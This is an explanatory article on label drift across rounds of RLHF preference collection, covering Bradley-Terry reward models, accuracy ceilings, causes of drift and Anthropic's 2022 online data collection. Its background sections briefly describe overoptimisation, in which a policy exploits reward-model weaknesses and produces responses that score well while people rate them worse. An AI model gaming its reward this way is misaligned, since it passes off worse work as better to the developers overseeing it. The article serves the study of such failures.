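# Label Drift Across Rounds of RLHF Data Collection

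## How preference labels are collected in rounds, and what can change between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Companies use it to turn language models, which at first only continue text, into assistants whose answers people like. The judgements come from raters, most of them paid contractors. Developers usually collect these judgements in rounds, often a week long, and retrain their models as new rounds arrive.

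Label drift is any change between rounds in how raters' labels relate to the predictions of a model trained on such labels. The same drift can result from changes in the raters' opinions, the texts they compare, the rules they follow, or who is in the group.

### The cycle

RLHF in its present form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. They trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agents learned to behave in ways that this network scored highly.

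Language-model developers use the same design with written answers instead of clips. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gave two commercial chatbots the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". One poem was in tidy rhyming couplets and ended with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymed loosely and played on the goldfish's three-second memory. In RLHF, the model in training, called the *policy*, usually generates both responses, and a rater reads them and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make one *comparison*. Neither poem is the correct answer, but Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winning response need only be better than the other, so a label can be useful for training even when both responses are bad.

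Developers then train a *reward model* on the comparisons. This is usually a language model that outputs a single number in place of text, and it stands in for the raters, who would cost far too much to consult on every response in a training run. Now the reinforcement learning starts: the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity that the policy maximises as

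total reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its size. Without such a penalty, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, language models often learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well. The trained policy then generates the responses for the next round, raters compare those, and the cycle begins again.

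### From choices to scores

Raters give choices and the policy needs scores. The link between them is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, a two-point lead to 88% and a three-point lead to 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

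To train the reward model, developers look for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, the ranking loss is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the rater's choice two points above the alternative and 2.13 if it scores that choice two points below, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss. Developers adjust the reward model to reduce the total loss over all comparisons.

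The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score does not change it. As a result, the scores of reward models from different rounds have no common zero. *Accuracy* avoids this problem by measuring the share of held-out comparisons (ones that developers kept out of training) in which the reward model scores the rater's choice higher. Random guessing yields 50%.

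Raters often give more detail than the loss uses. Some early projects had raters compare two responses on an eight-point scale, then kept only which response they preferred, so a slight preference and a strong one produced the same label. An even-numbered scale also has no midpoint, so it forces raters to choose between two equally good responses. Christiano and colleagues allowed ties, which they counted as half a vote for each clip, and discarded pairs that raters could not compare. These choices determine how many close comparisons enter the data and how they are labelled.

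### Why developers repeat the cycle

After one round of policy training, the reward model is out of date. It learned from the starting model's responses, and the policy now produces responses unlike those. The reward model may score these new responses highly because of gaps in its training, even if raters would not like them. If the policy is trained further on such scores, its reward rises while people rate its responses as worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

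The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels on the new policy's responses. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and found that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, proposes the same for language models and calls it "iterated online RLHF". Raters compare responses from a policy that should already score well, and developers mix the new comparisons with the old ones and train new reward models and policies on the mixture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that production pipelines are rarely a single pass, and that developers keep revising the evaluation prompts and safety policies along with the preference data.

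Developers must judge how often to repeat the cycle. Casper and colleagues warn that asking for new labels too soon wastes information in the existing ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Vendor contracts also affect the schedule. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, and a typical contract might run for six weeks. The early weeks go to calibration, as the buyer and vendor narrow down their goals and methods, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data than the late data. In such a contract, the collection method changes between the first and last weeks, along with the policy.

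Developers must also decide what to do with the old rounds. They can train the next reward model on the newest round alone, on all rounds together, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, as Wolf and colleagues describe. Combining rounds treats their labels as answers to the same question, which is safe as long as the question didn't change and the same sort of people answered it.

### What a round's data consist of

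Three things settle the contents of a round: which comparisons came up, who judged them, and which response each person chose. Write c for a prompt with its two responses, h for the rater, y for the label and gₜ for the written instructions in force in round t. The data of that round then follow the product

pₜ(c, h, y) = qₜ(c) × wₜ(h | c) × pₜ(y | c, h, gₜ)

The first factor, qₜ, is the distribution of prompts and response pairs, which depends on the incoming prompts and the current policy. The second is the chance that rater h receives pair c. The third is the chance that this rater gives the pair label y under these instructions.

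Casper and colleagues propose a similar split. In their model, developers draw raters from a population, the examples depend on the AI system and on the circumstances of sampling, and the label depends on the rater, on what the rater can see and on the context. Much of the formal work on RLHF uses simpler models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) draws every batch's labels from one preference function, which has no index for the round or the rater, and every batch's prompts from one fixed source, so only the responses can change from batch to batch. In *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues explain that a single fixed reward averages over everyone who gave feedback and treats each person's score for a given text as constant. Real labels vary with who answers and with unobserved factors that affect that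 person's judgement.

The reward model in a standard pipeline receives neither h nor gₜ. It sees the text and the label, and so it fits an average over whichever raters and rules produced the data:

sₜ(y | c) = Σₕ wₜ(h | c) × pₜ(y | c, h, gₜ)

### Four causes of drift

Each factor in the product can change, and the last can change either because the instructions are new or because the person's own judgement has shifted. This gives four causes, and some invented cases with the goldfish prompt show how they differ.

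**Response shift** is a change in qₜ. For example, in round one the policy offers a neat poem and a rambling one, and nearly every rater picks the neat one. By round five both poems are neat, and the same raters split evenly even though their tastes haven't changed. Some response shift is certain, because developers repeat the cycle to get labels on new kinds of response. It also reinforces itself. Casper and colleagues describe how features that the reward model overrates become steadily more common in the feedback data, while features that it underrates disappear, so raters get fewer chances to correct the mistake.

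**Instruction change** is a change in gₜ. The first guidelines ask for the more enjoyable poem. In round four the developer adds that "short" means eight lines at most, so raters who enjoy a twelve-line poem now mark it down, even though their taste hasn't changed. Removing ties from the rating scale is also an instruction change, because it changes the question raters are asked.

**Rater-pool change** is a change in wₜ. The vendor replaces general contractors with literature graduates, who find the couplets sing-song and prefer the loosely rhymed poem. The labels change even though no individual rater's judgment has. Where raters hold their own conversations with the model, they also write the prompts, so changing the raters also changes the prompts and causes a response shift.

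**Preference change** is a change in the last factor while the pair, the rater and the instructions stay the same. For example, a rater comparing two poems in January picks the one in couplets. In March, after reading several hundred machine-made couplets, the same rater compares the same poems under the same guidelines, picks the other one, and would pick it again the next day. Lambert's *Lecture 8* states that preferences "drift during and after labeling" and gives this as one reason why a single fixed score fits people badly. The claim is about people in general and does not specify how much the labels of paid raters move.

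Labels may change less between rounds than the raters' tastes do. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that developers have to train raters to agree with one another on the criteria. A rater who follows those criteria closely records the developer's standard, and could tire of couplets without labeling them any differently. Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow the instructions or their own values. If they follow their own values, new instructions will affect the labels less than the developer intended, and changes in the raters' tastes will affect them more.

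Raters also make random errors. A rater may choose differently between the same two poems on the same day, through inattention or because the poems seem equally good. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however much the two clips differ in quality. On that assumption, raters correctly label even a pair with an obvious winner only 95% of the time. A constant rate of random error lowers accuracy equally in every round, so it is not drift. But the rate can rise. Casper and colleagues mention boredom, time pressure and payment per item as sources of mistakes. If a tired rater makes more mistakes in week five, accuracy will fall even though the rater's preferences haven't changed.

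### Why accuracy alone cannot tell them apart

In the notation above, a reward model's accuracy on round t is

accuracyₜ = Σ꜀ qₜ(c) × sₜ(the response that the reward model scores higher | c)

Any change between rounds can affect a reward model's accuracy, so a drop in accuracy doesn't identify its cause. Suppose a developer tests a *stale* reward model, one whose training data ended before the round began, and its accuracy is 64%, down from 70%. The new pairs may be closer in quality, a new rule may have reversed some of the labels, or the old raters may have changed their minds. The drop could also come from new raters: if they provide 30% of the labels and agree with the reward model half the time, while the old raters still agree 70% of the time, overall accuracy is 64%. Changes can also cancel out, so a steady accuracy doesn't prove that nothing changed.

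Statisticians know this problem from other fields. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) discusses a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, but its accuracy in Maryland was 61%. Maryland might have more people of the kinds for whom the model was already less accurate, or of kinds that were rare in the training data. Or the same kind of person might have different odds of having a job in the two states. The paper's method divides the drop among these three explanations, but it can measure the last one only on kinds of people found in both states. To find them, it trains a classifier to predict which state a record came from and gives most weight to the records for which the classifier rates both states about equally likely.

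This method may be hard to apply to RLHF, because each new policy generates new responses and successive rounds may overlap little. Even with ample overlap, it would separate response shift from the other three causes but not separate those three from one another. Separating them requires a record of who labelled each comparison and under which rules. Identifying preference change also requires the same people to judge the same pair again. Anchor comparisons, a fixed set that raters relabel in later rounds, serve this purpose.

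"Label drift" covers all four causes here, though it sounds like a change in the raters alone. Deepchecks' *Label Drift*, the documentation of a monitoring tool, uses the term more narrowly for a change in the labels themselves, such as one category becoming more common. Tracking that would be almost useless for comparisons, because if the interface shuffles the two responses, each side wins about half the time whatever the raters think. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses *covariate shift* for a change in the inputs and *concept shift* for a change in the relation between input and label. By those definitions, response shift is covariate shift, and new rules, new raters and new tastes are all concept shift. However, *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that people who study data streams commonly call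 any change "concept drift".

A reward model can lose accuracy even if every rater's judgement stays the same. For example, a model that ranks clumsy poems accurately and polished poems inaccurately will get worse as polished poems make up more of the data. IEEE's *Concept drift* claims that only a changed relation between input and label harms predictions, which is too strong for reward models.

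## What theory and simulation predict when preferences stay fixed

Developers' own figures, such as the falling accuracies in Anthropic's 2022 paper, are hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy reward models lose when the policy changes but the raters, their instructions and their preferences stay the same. Only a fall larger than this baseline needs to be explained by changes in the raters, instructions or preferences.

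### The accuracy ceiling

Bradley-Terry scores determine only the probability of each choice, so even a reward model that knew the raters' true scores exactly would mispredict some choices. Its accuracy on a pair equals the probability that a rater picks the higher-scored response, which is 73% when the scores differ by one point, 62% at half a point and 52% at a tenth of a point. More data and larger models do not raise this limit on accuracy.

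The ceiling for a whole round is the average over its pairs, so it depends on how much the policy's responses vary in quality. Suppose the true scores of a policy's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Two responses drawn at random then differ by 1.1 points on average, and a perfect reward model reaches about 73% accuracy. If training halves the spread, the ceiling falls to about 63%. Training could plausibly do this, because it makes low-scoring responses rare and leaves raters to choose between two good ones.

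The way developers pair responses can also change the accuracy ceiling. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* pairs an ordinary response with the best of four from the same policy, which widens the margin between them. These pairs are easier to judge than two ordinary responses, so switching to them would raise accuracy even if nothing else changed.

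Real reward models fall short of the ceiling, and by more on close pairs, where a small scoring error can reverse the ranking. If a reward model ranks the truly better response higher 90% of the time at a gap of two points, its accuracy there is 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 80%. If it does so only 70% of the time at a gap of half a point, its accuracy there is about 55%.

Because of this ceiling, modest accuracy doesn't by itself show that a reward model approximates human preferences poorly. If every pair differed by 0.85 points, accuracy would be limited to 70% even for a population whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The same paper notes that Bradley-Terry reward models reach around 70% in practice and, in a common reading, takes this as a sign that they approximate human preferences poorly, which may be correct.

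When paired responses are closer in quality, the highest accuracy any reward model can reach is lower, whether the model is fresh or stale. Testing a fresh model and a stale one on the same batch, as Meta did for Llama 2, is therefore more informative than a single accuracy figure that falls from round to round.

### Unfamiliar responses

Policy training can also move responses very far from those the reward model learned from. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a measurement from Anthropic's 2022 paper in which the average ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and under the starting model exceeded exp(25), or about 70 billion, during training. Labels on the starting model's responses will include almost no responses like these.

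*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) isolates the effect in a small experiment that replaces text with points on a square. A fixed formula with many peaks and dips gave each point its true reward, and the policy began by picking points near the centre. The reward model was a neural network with four hidden units, too simple to fit the whole surface. It ranked pairs of points accurately near the centre, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved outwards. The true reward rose at first, then began to fall.

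Accuracy here meant agreement with the true ranking, with no random choices by raters. The maximum possible accuracy was therefore 100% throughout, even though closer pairs may have been harder for the network to rank. The judge was also a fixed formula, so the whole drop in accuracy came from changes in the policy and the limits of the network.

Ackermann and colleagues also give a general argument. Let θ₁ be the reward-model settings that best fit comparisons from the first policy, and θₜ the settings that best fit comparisons from the policy at step t. Then

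lossₜ(θ₁) ≥ lossₜ(θₜ)

where lossₜ is the ranking loss on the responses of policy t. This follows from the definition of θₜ, and it holds with unlimited data. The loss is strictly worse when no setting of the reward model reproduces the true scores, because the best compromise then depends on which responses matter most. Ackermann and colleagues call this covariate shift under misspecification, where misspecification means that the model has the wrong form.

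With limited data, even a reward model of the right form will make mistakes on rare responses. A larger reward model and more labels should therefore reduce this kind of drift, but they would not reduce drift caused by closer pairs.

### When one score cannot fit the group

Bradley-Terry gives every response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle. For example, raters comparing three responses to the same prompt might, as a group, prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time.

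Suppose the first round contains only A–B and B–C pairs, and raters prefer A to B and B to C 60% of the time. The reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 points, for each pair, and its accuracy is 60%, the highest possible on these pairs. This puts A 0.81 points above C, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 69% of the time.

In the next round the policy no longer produces B, and raters compare A with C. They pick A 40% of the time, just as they would have in the first round. The reward model's accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. A developer who saw only these figures might conclude that the raters had reversed their view of A.

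A reward model retrained on the new round alone scores C 0.41 above A and returns to 60% accuracy. One trained on equal numbers of all three pairs gives every response the same score, because each wins half its comparisons, so its predictions are no better than chance. In this example, including the old labels makes the retrained model worse, even though they are as true as when raters gave them.

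Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, in general, the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the other responses in the data. A response's score therefore depends on which responses it is compared with, and can change when a new policy produces different responses to compare it with.

If the best-fitting scores give the wrong preference probability for even one pair of responses, data from some other policy that can produce the same responses would yield different scores. Making one response of that pair more common and halving the probability of every other response produces such a policy. If the scores fit the preferences exactly, they don't depend on which policy generated the data. Munos and colleagues conclude that the reward model in RLHF must be completely relearned at each iteration.

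A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one rater ranks the responses C, A, B, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them A, B, C. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. If raters of these three types chose at random 40% of the time and otherwise followed their rankings, together they would produce the 60% cycle above.

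A group like this is also sensitive to changes in its membership. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types of people in almost equal numbers, where a slight change in the proportions changes which response the reward model scores highest. A small turnover of contractors would be enough to reverse the ranking, even if nobody's preferences changed.

It is unclear how much this matters for assistants. Munos and colleagues built their examples by hand, and they treat whether individuals have cyclic preferences as an old, unsettled question. Some indirect evidence comes from *pairwise preference models*, which read both responses together and output the probability that one wins. These models can represent a cycle.

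*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained a pairwise model and a Bradley-Terry model from the same starting model on the same data, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons for evaluating reward models. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the pairwise model scored 94.8% on reasoning, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley-Terry model. The two scored within two points of each other on chat and safety questions. A smaller base model showed the same pattern.

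The result is weak evidence that any misfit between single scores and ordinary conversation is small. A bad fit would probably produce a larger gap on chat, but RewardBench has one settled answer for each comparison, so it would not show cycles that come from disagreement between groups of raters.

### Four rounds with a rater that never changes

Wolf and colleagues simulated iterated RLHF with fixed preferences. They replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which gives a response the same score in every round.

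In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose between them. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, learned from these choices, and a policy with 410 million parameters trained against it for 6,000 steps. The team ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the gold model and the smaller reward model.

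After one round, the small reward model was unreliable once the policy had moved far from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues measure this distance as the KL divergence, the average log ratio in the penalty term of the training objective. The first-round policy's gold scores fell sharply below zero beyond a distance of about 200. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at such distances, regardless of which rounds of labels the reward model was trained on.

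The scores of the small model and the gold model came closer together with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and then levelled off, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues report gold scores and differences between score distributions, not accuracy by round, so their results cannot be compared with a developer's accuracies. But they show that fresh labels can help a great deal when the person or model giving them has not changed.

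*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found the same with a fixed preference model as judge. After three rounds of new comparisons, its policy won 78% of contests against one trained by the same basic method on a single fixed dataset. An improvement after relabelling therefore doesn't by itself show whether preferences have changed.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of using the old rounds. Training each reward model on all rounds together worked best, most clearly at distances of 50 to 200. Part of the gain came from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled reward model had four times as much as one trained on the latest round alone. A reward model trained on a fixed-size sample from all rounds had no such advantage but still did slightly better than one trained on only the newest labels.

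So in this simulation, old labels never hurt when the rater's preferences stayed fixed. If a developer found that adding old rounds made a reward model worse on new comparisons, the cause would probably be something the simulation leaves out, such as a change in the labeling rule, the rater pool or the raters' tastes. Another possible cause is a preference cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This cannot happen in the simulation because the gold model gives each response one score.

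The plateau is a less reliable guide to what developers should see. In the most successful configuration, the team reset the policy to the same starting model at the beginning of every round, so later rounds produced many responses similar to those in earlier ones. When the team instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. A developer who keeps training a policy towards new kinds of response, or replaces the underlying model, might see no plateau.

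In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues consider when repeated retraining reaches a stable point, where a reward model retrained on the responses it has encouraged comes out the same. One known guarantee of steady convergence requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's responses, a condition that reinforcement learning generally breaks. Responses and reward models could therefore keep shifting from round to round even if the rater's preferences never change.

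### Recovering accuracy without new labels

If a reward model has gone stale only because the responses changed, the old labels still hold the right information, so a developer should be able to repair the model without collecting new labels. If the raters' judgements have changed, the developer can't learn how from the old labels. Two groups of researchers have tried to repair reward models without new labels.

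Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons. A pair that the new policy would often produce counts for more in training, and a pair that it has abandoned counts for less. The weight of a pair is

w = [πₜ(chosen) × πₜ(rejected)] / [π₁(chosen) × π₁(rejected)]

where π₁ is the policy that wrote the old responses and πₜ is the current one. In the full formula, the top and bottom also contain the probability that raters prefer the chosen response to the rejected one. That probability is the same on both sides, so it cancels. The cancellation is the assumption of fixed preferences. Had raters' judgements changed between rounds, a ratio of new to old preference probabilities would remain, and nobody could calculate it without new labels.

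In the experiment with points on a square, retraining the reward model on reweighted old data restored its accuracy around the policy's new position. After three stages, the policy was close to the best possible, without any new labels.

The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. In a summarisation task judged by a fixed gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary training and 73.6% with the new method. But the new method also changes the penalty term to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original model. In a separate single run, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with ordinary training plus the new penalty, and 71.7% with the full method, so most of the gain came from the penalty.

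The weights were also nearly equal. To keep a few extreme pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.01. The full method did better than the change of penalty alone, but weights so close to one probably corrected little of the shift.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a different method, DIAL, which trains a reward model on old labeled comparisons and new unlabeled responses. One part of the network, the critic, learns to distinguish old responses from new ones using the reward model's internal representations. The rest of the network learns representations that the critic can't tell apart, while continuing to learn from the old labels. If this succeeds, good new responses should be represented like good old ones and receive similar scores.

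To test the method on a shifting policy, Wu and Choudhury used 227 prompts from a benchmark of borderline requests, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The policy had to comply with the harmless requests and refuse the harmful ones. After each of 20 passes of policy training, they sampled a new response to every prompt and adapted the reward model to these responses. The policy improved faster and did better on an evaluation set than one trained with an unadapted reward model.

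This experiment measured how often the policy complied or refused correctly, but not how accurate the reward model was on the new responses. A natural explanation for the better policy is that the reward model regained accuracy, but DIAL has not directly shown this for a policy in training.

Wu and Choudhury did measure accuracy for other kinds of change. In one test, they trained reward models on Reddit posts that a language model had rewritten in formal English, then evaluated them on posts in the original style. Without adaptation, accuracy averaged 67% over three forums. DIAL raised it to 70%, and a reward model trained on labelled posts in the original style reached 73%.

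The rewritten posts and the originals had the same votes from the same users, so preferences had not changed, but DIAL still recovered only a little over half of the loss. In a harder test, which moved from fragments of student essays to complete essays, DIAL raised the correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.58, while using labels on complete essays raised it to 0.86.

If a repair without new labels restores accuracy on a new policy's responses, the lost accuracy was due to response shift, because the repair used no information about the raters' current opinions. Any accuracy the repair fails to restore may also have been lost to response shift, since these methods don't fully restore accuracy even when preferences are known to be constant.

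DIAL can also fail without any sign in the old data. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a reward model that learns to pick the odd one out when it is a vegetable among fruits. Given a fruit among vegetables, the model could match the new fruit to the old ones and keep choosing "not fruit", which is now the wrong answer.

### The assumption of a fixed oracle

DIAL comes with a guarantee, which shows what this branch of theory takes for granted. The reward model's error on new responses is at most

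error on old responses + (K/2) × distance between old and new responses

where K limits how sharply the reward model's score can change between similar responses. Both errors count disagreements with the same true reward function. If raters had one reward function in January and another in March, the bound would need a further term for the difference between them, and no amount of unlabelled text would show how large it was.

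*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that a single preference function, which it calls an *oracle*, stays the same in every round. Its theory is more general than Bradley-Terry because it does not require each response to have a single score, and so allows preferences to form cycles.

The paper's main theorem is that after enough rounds, one of the policies will come close to the best attainable, because the collected data leave less and less uncertainty about responses that the policy has not yet produced. The argument works only if preferences stay fixed, so that a comparison from the first round is still valid evidence in the last. A simulation with a gold reward model makes the same assumption in practice.

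Because these theoretical models and simulations assume fixed preferences, they can show how much label drift occurs without preference change, but not whether preferences changed in real data or by how much.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) is an exception because it considers preferences that change. Its subject is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper points out that the standard methods, including DPO, assume the reward is constant over time, and it argues that they treat changes in preference as label noise.

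Suppose raters preferred response A to response B 80% of the time in the early rounds and 30% of the time in the later ones, and a developer pools equal numbers of both. A wins 55% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.2 points above B, the same gap it would learn if raters had split 55 to 45 in every round. It still ranks A above B on later comparisons, where it agrees with raters 30% of the time. Telling the two cases apart requires the date of each label, which the standard ranking loss doesn't use.

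## Anthropic's report on five weeks of online collection

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in 2022 by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, is the earliest detailed account of collecting preference labels for an assistant round by round. The paper predates ChatGPT, its largest models had 52 billion parameters, and its assistant could not search the internet. But researchers still train reward models on its comparisons, which Anthropic released as hh-rlhf, for "helpful and harmless". *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes fifty-four such models and cites the dataset's wide use as a reason for choosing it.

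### Three sets of comparisons

Anthropic's raters chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each of the model's turns, they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from their choice. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Raters also marked the strength of each preference. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. This filter removed comparisons in every phase, but probably more in later ones, when the responses were closer in quality. Without it, accuracy might have fallen further.

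The helpfulness comparisons form three sets, which differ in which system wrote the responses. The *base* set has 44,000 comparisons of responses from a language model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt always contained some exemplary assistant dialogues. The *rejection-sampling* set has 52,000 comparisons. The same model wrote several candidate responses, usually 16, and the interface showed the one that a reward model trained on the base set scored highest. The *online* set has 22,000 comparisons of responses from a succession of RLHF policies, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

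Anthropic also asked raters to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful response. Of the resulting 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 42,000 are in the base set and none are in the online set, so only the helpfulness data can show a trend.

During the online phase, Anthropic added each new batch of comparisons to all the existing ones. It then trained new reward models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and new policies, instead of continuing to train the old ones.

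RLHF tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which would have narrowed the data. To counter this, Anthropic deployed several policies at once, from different weeks and stages of training, so the two responses in a pair could come from different policies. Such pairs probably differed more in quality than two responses from one policy, which would have made them easier to judge.

### One reward model, three accuracies

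When the online phase ended, Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on held-out helpfulness comparisons from each set. Its accuracy was 74% on the base set, 70% on the rejection-sampling set and 67% on the online set.

A single reward model produced all three figures, and it had trained on comparisons from all three sets, including the newest. The drop from 74% to 67% therefore means that the later comparisons were harder to predict even for a model with fresh data, not that the model had become outdated. A reward model trained on the base set alone would probably have scored below 67% on the online set.

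The 67% accuracy also covers the whole online phase, with no weekly breakdown, so it does not show whether accuracy fell gradually over the five weeks or dropped suddenly when RLHF policies replaced rejection sampling.

Bai and colleagues read the fall as a sign that good responses were getting harder to tell apart. Their reward model's scores rose from the base set to the rejection-sampling set to the online set, which supports one part of this reading, that the responses were improving. They saw this as a reason for optimism about online training, because comparisons among good responses could help later reward models learn finer distinctions.

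### How far shrinking gaps could explain the fall

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, accuracy depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. If every pair in a set had the same gap, and the reward model always ranked the better response higher, the gap would be

gap = ln( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) )

This gives a typical gap of 1.05 points for the base set, 0.85 for the rejection-sampling set and 0.71 for the online set. A one-third drop in that gap would explain the entire fall, even if the raters had not changed.

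Real sets contain a mixture of gaps. If the true scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 1.07 points matches 74%, and one of about 0.67 points matches 67%.

A narrowing of that size is plausible. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve varies only about 54% as much as a single draw. If the reward model behind the rejection-sampling set had judged quality perfectly, showing raters only the best candidates would therefore have lowered the highest possible accuracy from 74% to about 65%. The observed fall to 70% was smaller, as one would expect if the reward model selected imperfectly or if some pairs compared a selected response with an ordinary one.

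The fit still doesn't identify the cause, because every accuracy between 50% and 100% corresponds to some gap. Other changes could also have lowered accuracy to 67%. For example, accuracy would have been the same if the gap had stayed at 1.05 and raters had begun to answer at random 29% of the time (0.71 × 74% + 0.29 × 50% = 67%).

A shrinking gap between the reward model's scores for two responses could mean that the responses are better matched or that the raters are less consistent. A reward model trained on careless labels gives the two responses closer scores because closer scores predict those labels better.

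### Why high-scoring pairs are harder

In another analysis, which did not separate the data by collection phase, Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, then raised the threshold step by step. The reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They attribute this to three combined effects. Sophisticated responses may be harder to tell apart and may require a more capable reward model. Very good responses are rare in the training data, so the reward model has learned less about them. Two high-scoring responses will also have similar scores.

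Larger models and more labels can help with sophisticated or rare responses, though not with similar scores. The paper includes a rough fit of accuracy on helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons in its training data. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about one percentage point, and so does quadrupling the model's size. With base-10 logarithms the gains are less than half as large. By this fit, making up seven points through extra data alone would take at least a hundred times as many comparisons. The fit describes the base and rejection-sampling data, so it may understate the value of examples from the thin upper end, but it makes a simple shortage of labels an unlikely explanation for most of the fall.

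The threshold analysis strengthens the case for response shift because it shows, without using dates, that accuracy falls as response quality rises. But high-scoring responses come disproportionately from the later phases, so a threshold on score also selects later labels, and the result may partly reflect changes in the raters.

### The equal-size experiment

Raters clearly preferred the online policy to one trained only on the base and rejection-sampling sets. Bai and colleagues point out that the comparison was unfair because the online policy was trained using about 20% more data and better settings, and its reward model could process conversations twice as long.

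They therefore ran a controlled test with two reward models, one trained on the 44,000 base comparisons and the other on an equally large mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, for helpfulness only and with identical settings, and had raters compare the two policies at several stages of training. Raters clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

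The labels that the reward model predicted least accurately were thus more useful than an equal number of the easy labels they replaced, so low accuracy on a round is a poor reason to discard it.

The experiment is ambiguous evidence about preference change. Fresh labels also helped in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, where the judge's preferences never changed. But raters judged Anthropic's final comparison late in the project. If their tastes had changed by then, the mixture would have captured some of the newer tastes, which would also have given its policy an advantage.

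### Predicted and actual gains

Anthropic's raters also compared snapshots of the final online policy from various points in its training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The reward model had predicted much larger gains than the raters' choices showed. Appendix B.4 of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines the discrepancy by calculating the ratings in four ways.

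The naive Elo prediction uses the scores from training. Each snapshot answered a set of held-out prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers converted the scores to Elo at about 174 points per unit of score. The prompts were unfinished conversations with earlier assistant turns written by other models, so the snapshot wrote only the final reply. In the raters' tests, the two competing snapshots wrote every assistant turn.

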